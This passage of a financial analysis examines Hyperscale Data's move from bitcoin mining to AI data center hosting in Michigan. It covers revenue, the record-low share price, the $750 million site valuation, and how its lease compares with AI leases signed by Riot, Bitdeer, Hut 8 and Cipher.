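| Everything else | $4 million | 9% |

*All amounts are the company's rounded, preliminary figures; the last row is the remainder of the $44 million total.*

Bitcoin mining was the only data center business large enough for the company to list separately, and it earned about half as much as the crane business. Most of the mining machines were in Michigan and are now off. Without the one-time settlement payment, first-quarter revenue would have been about $34 million, close to the second quarter's. Ault Lending, the group's lending and investment arm, also counts gains and losses on shares it owns as revenue, even if it has not sold them. A good quarter for revenue can therefore partly reflect higher stock prices.

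In March the company forecast revenue of $180 million to $200 million for 2026. Revenue for the first three quarters was about $124 million, so the company would need at least $56 million in the fourth quarter to reach the bottom of that range, about 25% more than in the third. The AI contract can add very little to fourth-quarter revenue, because the first hall was due to start up in December at the earliest.

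If both phases were running, the contract would bring in $15 million a quarter at the flat price, three times the first-quarter mining revenue and a third of the whole group's third-quarter revenue. That income would matter more after the planned split from Ault Capital Group, which will take the crane, hotel, defense and lending businesses. The remaining company would be simpler but would lose most of its present revenue.

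### The share price falls to a record low

The shares fell about 17% to a record low of $0.1984 on 2 September, the day the company announced the end of mining in Michigan. That was about 4 cents on the share count before the reverse split. The Block reported a low of $0.22 that morning and calculated that the shares had lost more than 76% since the start of 2026.

The day's fall took about $5.5 million off the value of the company's listed shares, which had been worth about $32.5 million. That loss is tiny compared with the $1.2 billion contract, because the stock market valued the whole company at so little even before the announcement.

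Dilution is one likely cause of the long decline. The ATM offering allowed the company to sell shares worth eleven times its market value at the September low. Investors who expect a company to keep selling shares may sell theirs first, which lowers the price, so the company has to issue more shares to raise the same amount of money. The reverse split had taken effect only nine days earlier, and investors often see a reverse split as a sign that more share sales are coming. But the offering had been public since June, so dilution explains the months of decline better than a drop on a single day.

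The announcement contained some bad news. The mining income had ended sooner than planned, and the first AI hall was not close to ready. Investors still did not know who the customer was or whether it could pay, and they may have concluded that the AI income would arrive late. If so, the later delay to December proved them right.

A rough calculation supports the idea that investors doubted the contract. At a 10% discount rate, ten years of fees at the flat price are worth about $299 million after electricity at 5 cents. Subtracting $120 million for construction leaves about $179 million, excluding any extension. In September, all the listed shares together were worth less than a sixth of that. Investors may have given the contract little chance of working out as planned, thought the rest of the company was worth far less than it owed, or expected new shareholders to receive much of the benefit.

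The company's record also gave investors reason to be cautious about the large figures it announced. It had accumulated large losses, and it had abandoned a plan to build up $100 million of bitcoin less than about a year after announcing it. None of this proves why the shares fell 17% on 2 September. A small, low-priced stock can move that much because a few holders sell, and the company itself could have been selling shares through the ATM offering that day.

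### The $750 million minimum price

Management thinks the stock market badly undervalues the company, arguing that it trades at a steep discount to other data center companies. Twelve days after the shares hit their record low, Hyperscale Data set a minimum sale price of $750 million for the Michigan site, about 28 times the market value of all its listed shares at the low.

The market value of the common shares differs from the value of the site because lenders and preferred shareholders, who receive a fixed dividend, are paid first if the company closes. The preferred shareholders' claim was $90 million at the end of 2025, according to edgar.tools. If a buyer paid $750 million for the site, subtracting that claim, the $188 million of liabilities and about $75 million to finish construction would leave roughly $397 million for common shareholders. That is about $2.80 a share, 14 times the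 September low, even if all the other businesses were worth nothing. The result is approximate because the liabilities are from the end of 2025.

No buyer appears to have offered the $750 million minimum price, which an owner can set at any level. For the 20 MW under contract, it comes to $37.5 million per megawatt, far above Cleary Gottlieb's range for the cost of building a new AI data center, excluding computers. A buyer might pay extra for a signed customer and an existing power connection, but is unlikely to pay three or four times the construction cost.

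If the site gets its planned 340 MW, the price would be about $2.9 million per megawatt available to customers' computers, with almost all of the construction still to pay for.

Management's $750 million valuation of the site also fits poorly with how the company has raised money. If the valuation is right, the shares sold at around 20 cents were worth many times that, and the company sold them at existing shareholders' expense. A company that believed this would normally borrow, sell part of the site or bring in a partner before selling more stock. The search for a loan that began in October is more consistent with that belief than the June share offering.

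## How does the deal compare with other bitcoin miners' AI contracts?

Hyperscale Data's price looks high. Riot and Bitdeer, two much larger bitcoin miners, signed AI contracts in 2026 that average about $2.4 million per megawatt a year, compared with $3 million at Dowagiac. The $1.2 billion headline value isn't directly comparable with other miners' figures because it includes both extensions, while theirs usually cover only the initial term. Without the extensions, Hyperscale Data's contract is worth about $600 million at a flat price.

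### The other contracts

On 10 August, Riot Platforms (2026) announced a 20-year lease for 191 MW at its Rockdale mining site in Texas. The lease is worth $9.1 billion, or $16.1 billion if the customer uses two five-year extensions. Riot describes the customer only as a "leading frontier AI lab", but press reports have identified it as Anthropic. In November the same lab leased another 910 MW at Riot's Corsicana campus for $28 billion over 15 years, according to 品傳媒's *Riot與前沿AI實驗室簽910MW、15年租約 長期合約營收達380億美元* (2026).

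Bitdeer is leasing 121 MW in Tydal, Norway, to Volta Infrastructure, a neocloud founded in 2026. The Energy Mag's *Anthropic Deal Underpins Bitdeer's $4.7 Billion Norway AI Lease* gives the value as $4.7 billion over 16 years, or about $8 billion with an eight-year extension. It also reports that Volta can leave without a fee after ten years. Lowenstein Sandler's *Lowenstein Represents Bitdeer in $4.7B, 16-Year Data Center Lease for Norway Campus*, a notice from Bitdeer's lawyers, gives the same value and lease lengths but omits the exit right. Volta is therefore committed for ten years, the same length as the commitment at Dowagiac.

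Hut 8 has leased out its Beacon Point campus in Texas in two halves of 352 MW. The first lease, in May, was worth $9.8 billion over 15 years, or $25.1 billion with three five-year extensions, according to Bloomberg Law's *Hut 8 to Lease Texas AI Data Center* (2026). The same customer leased the second half in July for another $9.8 billion, according to 中财网's *Hut 8签98亿AI数据中心15年大单 股价早盘涨5%* (2026).

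On 1 December, Hut 8 (2026) announced a third deal, an 18-year, $7.2 billion lease with an unnamed AI developer. secwatch.observer's *Hut 8 signs 18-year $7.2B lease with frontier AI developer* (2026), a summary of the company's filing, puts the total at about $21.3 billion with two ten-year renewals. The lease covers 200 MW of utility capacity, which includes cooling and losses. That would support about 154 MW of critical capacity at the ratio of 1.3 estimated for Dowagiac, or about 141 MW at Beacon Point's ratio of about 1.4. Beacon Point has 1,000 MW of approved supply for 704 MW of computers.

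Cipher, now called Cipher Digital, agreed to extend the lease at its Barber Lake site in Texas from 10 years to 20, and the contracted revenue rose to $9.1 billion, according to NewsBTC's *Cipher Digital Starts Booking HPC Lease Revenue as $9.1B Contract Takes Shape* (2026). The 2025 lease gave the neocloud Fluidstack 207 MW of critical capacity, and Google guaranteed part of the rent. The price per megawatt below assumes that the capacity hasn't changed.

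| Contract | Critical capacity | Initial term | Extensions | Value without / with extensions | Per MW a year, initial term | Customer | Credit support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscale Data, Michigan | 20 MW | 10 years | 2 × 5 years | $0.6bn / $1.2bn | $3.0m | Unnamed neocloud | $5.6m deposit |
| Riot, Rockdale | 191 MW | 20 years | 2 × 5 years | $9.1bn / $16.1bn | $2.4m | AI lab, reportedly Anthropic | Guarantee not final in August |
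| Riot, Corsicana | 910 MW | 15 years | 2 × 5 years | $28bn / $54bn | $2.1m | Same AI lab | Not disclosed |
| Bitdeer, Tydal | 121 MW | 16 years | 1 × 8 years | $4.7bn / $8bn | $2.4m | Volta | $1.3bn in letters of credit, conditional |
| Cipher, Barber Lake | 207 MW | 20 years | Not disclosed | $9.1bn / not disclosed | $2.2m | Fluidstack | Google guarantees part |
| Hut 8, Beacon Point (each lease) | 352 MW | 15 years | 3 × 5 years | $9.8bn / $25.1bn | $1.9m | Unnamed, highly rated company | Customer's own credit |
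| Hut 8, December lease | about 141–154 MW | 18 years | 2 × 10 years | $7.2bn / $21.3bn | $2.6m–$2.8m | Unnamed AI developer | Not disclosed |

*The Hyperscale Data row assumes a flat price. The prices per megawatt are calculated from the published totals.*

### Comparing prices over the same years

These averages cover terms of different lengths, which distorts the comparison. Hut 8's December lease and Bitdeer's both have a 3% escalator, so the average price rises with every year that the calculation includes. If the fee in the first year is *F*, the total over *n* years is:

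total = *F* × (1.03ⁿ − 1) ÷ 0.03

Hut 8's December lease is worth $7.2 billion over 18 years, which implies about $307 million in the first year if rent rises 3% annually. Another 20 years at the same rate of increase bring the total to $21.3 billion, matching the published figure. The same calculation reproduces the published totals for Bitdeer, Riot's Rockdale lease and Beacon Point, and comes within 2% for Corsicana. The companies seem to have valued their extensions by assuming the same annual rent increases would continue, without separately forecasting market prices.

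Applied Digital, another data center company with roots in crypto, has a 150 MW contract that would be worth $12.7 billion if it ran for 33 years, according to Faisal (2026) in *Applied Digital Signs $5.4 Billion, 18-Year Hyperscaler Lease*.

Hyperscale Data has published only one total for its first 20 MW, so nobody can check its escalator this way. The table below shows what its price would be with and without an escalator.

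| Average price per MW a year | Year 1 | Years 1–10 | Years 1–20 | First capacity due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscale Data, flat price | $3.0m | $3.0m | $3.0m | December 2026 |
| Hyperscale Data, 3% escalator | $2.2m | $2.6m | $3.0m | December 2026 |
| Hut 8, December lease | $2.0m–$2.2m | $2.3m–$2.5m | $2.7m–$2.9m | By mid-2027 |
| Bitdeer, Tydal | $1.9m | $2.2m | $2.6m | December 2026 |
| Riot, Rockdale | $1.8m | $2.0m | $2.4m | December 2027 |
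| Riot, Corsicana | $1.7m | $1.9m | $2.2m | September 2027 |
| Cipher, Barber Lake | $1.6m | $1.9m | $2.2m | Late 2026 |
| Applied Digital, 150 MW | $1.5m | $1.8m | $2.1m | First half of 2028 |
| Hut 8, Beacon Point | $1.5m | $1.7m | $2.0m | 2028 (second lease) |

*Calculated from the published totals, with a 3% escalator for every contract except the flat-price row. The 20-year averages count extensions where the initial term is shorter.*

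Over twenty years, Hyperscale Data's price is about 26% above Riot's at Rockdale, 16% above Bitdeer's, and no more than 12% above Hut 8's December lease. The gap with Bitdeer, at least, is much smaller than the gap between their initial-term averages.

A flat price would be harder to explain, because the Dowagiac customer would be paying 56% more than Volta in the first year, and 69% more than Riot's customer at Rockdale. Since escalators are common in these contracts, Hyperscale Data's estimate probably includes one, which would make the initial term worth less than $600 million.

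### Why might Hyperscale Data's price be higher?

Electricity could account for the whole difference. Volta reimburses Bitdeer for electricity on top of the $2.4 million. The $9.1 billion probably doesn't include electricity either, because Riot expects to keep 80% to 90% of the Rockdale revenue as net operating income (revenue minus the cost of running the property). Electricity at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour would cost about $570,000 per megawatt a year, or 24% of Riot's price, which is more than the 10% to 20% that Riot's forecast leaves for all operating costs.

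If Hyperscale Data's fee includes electricity at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, about $2.43 million per megawatt remains for everything else. Riot and Bitdeer get almost exactly that amount, so the simplest explanation for Hyperscale Data's higher fee is that it includes electricity.

The comparison also depends on who pays the other running costs. Hut 8's December lease is triple-net, so the tenant pays for taxes, insurance and maintenance, according to *Hut 8 Signs 18-Year, $7.2 Billion AI Data Center Lease* (Faisal, 2026). Hut 8 therefore expects all of the rent, which averages $400 million a year, to be net operating income. A colocation owner such as Hyperscale Data has to pay at least its own staff out of the fee. After costs, Hut 8 may well earn more per megawatt than Hyperscale Data.

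Size can't be the main factor in the price per megawatt, because two small deals have very different prices. The chip maker AMD rents 25 MW from Riot at Rockdale, and its base rent was about $7.7 million in the third quarter of 2026, or $1.2 million per megawatt a year. Kyndryl's 10 MW deal is priced at $3.15 million per megawatt. Small sites do often cost more per megawatt, because the owner spreads the engineering, security and staff over fewer computers. The two prices also cover different things, since AMD reimburses Riot for fit-out work on top of its rent and Kyndryl's price includes running the data center.

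A customer with weak credit may have to pay more. In the earlier example, a 5% chance of failure each year cut the expected revenue from the initial term by about 24%, so an owner facing that risk would value $3 million from a weak customer about as highly as $2.3 million from one certain to pay. The highly rated customer at Beacon Point does pay one of the lowest prices in the table.

Volta is also a new neocloud, but it has arranged bank guarantees, which carry a fee. If the banks charged 2% a year on $1.3 billion, for example, Volta would pay them $26 million a year, or about $215,000 per megawatt. Including that fee, its cost would average about $2.6 million per megawatt a year over the initial term. The Dowagiac customer may instead be paying its landlord extra for accepting a small deposit.

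Customers also seem to pay more for power they can use soon. Hut 8's December lease uses a connection that already works, and the company expects to finish construction in the second quarter of 2027. Over twenty years, the lease's price is at least a third higher than at Beacon Point, where the second lease starts delivering in 2028. Bitdeer, whose first phase is due by 31 December 2026, also charges more than the projects due in 2028. Cipher is an exception, but its customer agreed to the original terms in 2025. Hyperscale Data promised its first 10 MW within 90 days of signing, faster than any of these companies. If the customer paid extra for speed, Hyperscale Data has already failed to deliver part of what it sold.

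The company may also have been optimistic. Its first estimate, in June, works out at $2.5 million per megawatt a year, close to the market price, but it later raised that estimate by 20%. Other miners' totals also assume that every customer pays in full, but they are easier to check because the miners publish separate values for the initial term and the extensions.

The published terms don't show which of these explanations is right. The price is high enough to need explaining but not implausibly high, particularly if it includes electricity.

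### What credit support looks like in practice

Hyperscale Data differs most clearly from its larger competitors in what happens if the customer stops paying. Bitdeer expects about $1.3 billion in letters of credit, or bank promises to pay if its customer, Volta, doesn't. JPMorgan Chase affiliates and another institution are arranging them. They would cover more than five years of payments at the first-year price, or about half of everything Volta owes before it can leave the contract at no charge.

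Hyperscale Data's deposit covers about 1% of the initial term. To match Bitdeer's protection per megawatt, it would need about $215 million.

Bitdeer doesn't have this protection yet, because the letters of credit are still subject to conditions. Bitdeer can end the lease if Volta misses certain deadlines for providing them, but it would then have a nearly finished data center and no customer.

Volta's income is also less certain than its payments to Bitdeer. Anthropic will buy $10 billion of computing from Volta over six years, some of it from Tydal, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Energy Mag. But Volta has to pay Bitdeer for at least ten years. For the last four, it will need new customers or an extension from Anthropic, and the letters of credit matter most in those years.

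At Barber Lake, Google's guarantee does a similar job. In return, Google received warrants, which are rights to buy Cipher shares at a set price. They let Google profit if Cipher's shares do well, but they can also make Cipher's accounts hard to read. Reiner (2026) reports in *Cipher Q3 Profit Rests on $127M Google Warrant Gain* that Cipher's third-quarter profit of $31.6 million included a non-cash gain of $127.2 million on the warrants. Without that gain, the company would have lost about $96 million.

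Credit support also helps an owner borrow. Riot was still finalizing a guarantee from an investment-grade company when it announced the Rockdale lease, but Morgan Stanley had already provided $573 million of interim financing, or $3 million per megawatt. On the same terms, Hyperscale Data could borrow $60 million, most of the $74.8 million it still had to spend in November. It has no such guarantee, and it seems to have started looking for a long-term loan only four months after signing.

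At Riot's Corsicana site, the customer pays for most of the construction. The work should cost about $6 million per megawatt, the same as Hyperscale Data's June budget, but Riot provides only $2 million of that. A project loan, which the customer repays, covers the rest. If nobody will lend, the customer funds the work and deducts the cost from its rent. Hyperscale Data's customer also contributes an undisclosed amount.

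### How earlier conversions have gone

Some miners already earn most of their money from AI. TeraWulf's revenue rose by 50.7% to $76.2 million in the third quarter of 2026, and AI leases made up about 83% of it, according to EconoTimes' *TeraWulf Revenue Climbs 50.7% as HPC Leasing Reaches 83% of Sales* (2026). HPC, or high-performance computing, is the industry's usual label for AI hosting. TeraWulf's mining revenue fell by 69.5% over the same year, but the added rent more than made up for the loss.

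Cipher is at an earlier stage. It recorded its first AI rent in the third quarter, from its Black Pearl site in Texas. But its mining revenue fell to $20.8 million from $71.7 million a year earlier, and its total revenue was $26.7 million, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cipher Digital Q3 2026* (2026). The new rent therefore replaced at most $6 million of the $51 million drop in mining revenue. Cipher's halls at Barber Lake should open between the fourth quarter and early 2027.

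Hyperscale Data has the same kind of gap between the end of mining and the start of rent, but Cipher can cover it more easily because it can borrow. Cipher sold $850 million of convertible bonds that pay no interest to help fund the longer Barber Lake lease, according to 金融界's *Cipher Mining(CIFR.US)Q3电话会* (2026). The lease's extension from ten years to twenty is encouraging for Hyperscale Data because it shows that a neocloud may commit to a longer stay before its first term has really begun, though Cipher also agreed to invest more in the site. Cipher's chief executive, Tyler Page, told investors that the company now settles a building's design before it signs a lease, because construction costs are rising across the industry. Hyperscale Data was still working on engineering design ten weeks after signing.

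Riot's AMD project is the closest match to Dowagiac in size. Riot announced the lease on 16 January 2026 and had delivered the first 25 MW by the end of June, at most 165 days later, on time and on budget. Hyperscale Data reached 165 days from signing on 5 December, without having announced that any of its 20 MW was in service. Riot has its own engineering and procurement teams and had $548.9 million in cash at the end of June, so it could order equipment without waiting for a lender.

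Large projects also run late. In November 2025, the neocloud CoreWeave cut its revenue forecast because a developer had fallen behind on a data center. Press reports identified the data center as Core Scientific's site in Denton, Texas. Core Scientific, a former mining giant, kept CoreWeave as a customer. The customer at Dowagiac could also lose income if that site is delayed.

Hut 8's December lease has the highest disclosed transition cost. To free about 200 MW, Hut 8 has to remove machines belonging to American Bitcoin, a mining company in which it holds a large stake. Hut 8's subsidiaries agreed to pay $25 million upfront, $25 million for the removal and up to $410.7 million in monthly payments over three years.

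Together that is up to $461 million, or about 14 months of the new lease's average rent. It works out to $2.3 million per megawatt of supply, nearly eight times what a megawatt of 20 J/TH mining machines would earn in a year after electricity costs at a hashprice of $40. Hut 8 may be willing to pay so much because an existing connection lets it start collecting rent in 2027, and because it owns shares in American Bitcoin and so gets some of the benefit back.

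Hyperscale Data owned the machines at Dowagiac, so it had nobody to compensate and gave up only a small mining profit, which made its conversion easier in this respect.

Riot, like Hyperscale Data, sold bitcoin to pay for construction. In the first nine months of 2026 it sold 20,264 coins for about $1.5 billion, but it issued no new shares and still had 2,418 coins at the end of September. Riot's shareholders therefore kept their full stake in its new leases, while Hyperscale Data has diluted its shareholders by selling new stock.

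### An industry leaving mining

The leases from Riot, Hut 8, Bitdeer and Cipher's Barber Lake, plus CleanSpark's $6.6 billion lease, total about $94 billion, mostly for initial terms. The initial term of Hyperscale Data's contract is worth less than 1% of that. PRISM MarketView's *CleanSpark and Core Scientific Bet Big on AI* (2026) reports that Core Scientific plans to stop mining completely by 31 December, and names American Bitcoin as one of the few listed companies still focused on mining. But American Bitcoin is losing the 200 MW of space it rents from Hut 8. With 20 J/TH machines, that space would provide about 10,000 PH/s, or 1% of the bitcoin network's computing power. Basis Desk's *Bitcoin Miners Restructure Power and Evict Rigs for AI* (2026) describes similar moves at the miners Soluna and MARA.

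Much of this construction depends on borrowed money. In late November, the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system and called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", Reuters reported. In Bitdeer's lease, for example, Anthropic's payments to Volta help support Volta's payments to Bitdeer, which plans to borrow more to finish the building. Nvidia has invested in Volta, which will fill the building with Nvidia's processors. If lenders become more cautious, companies with guaranteed rent will probably still find loans, but Hyperscale Data may not.
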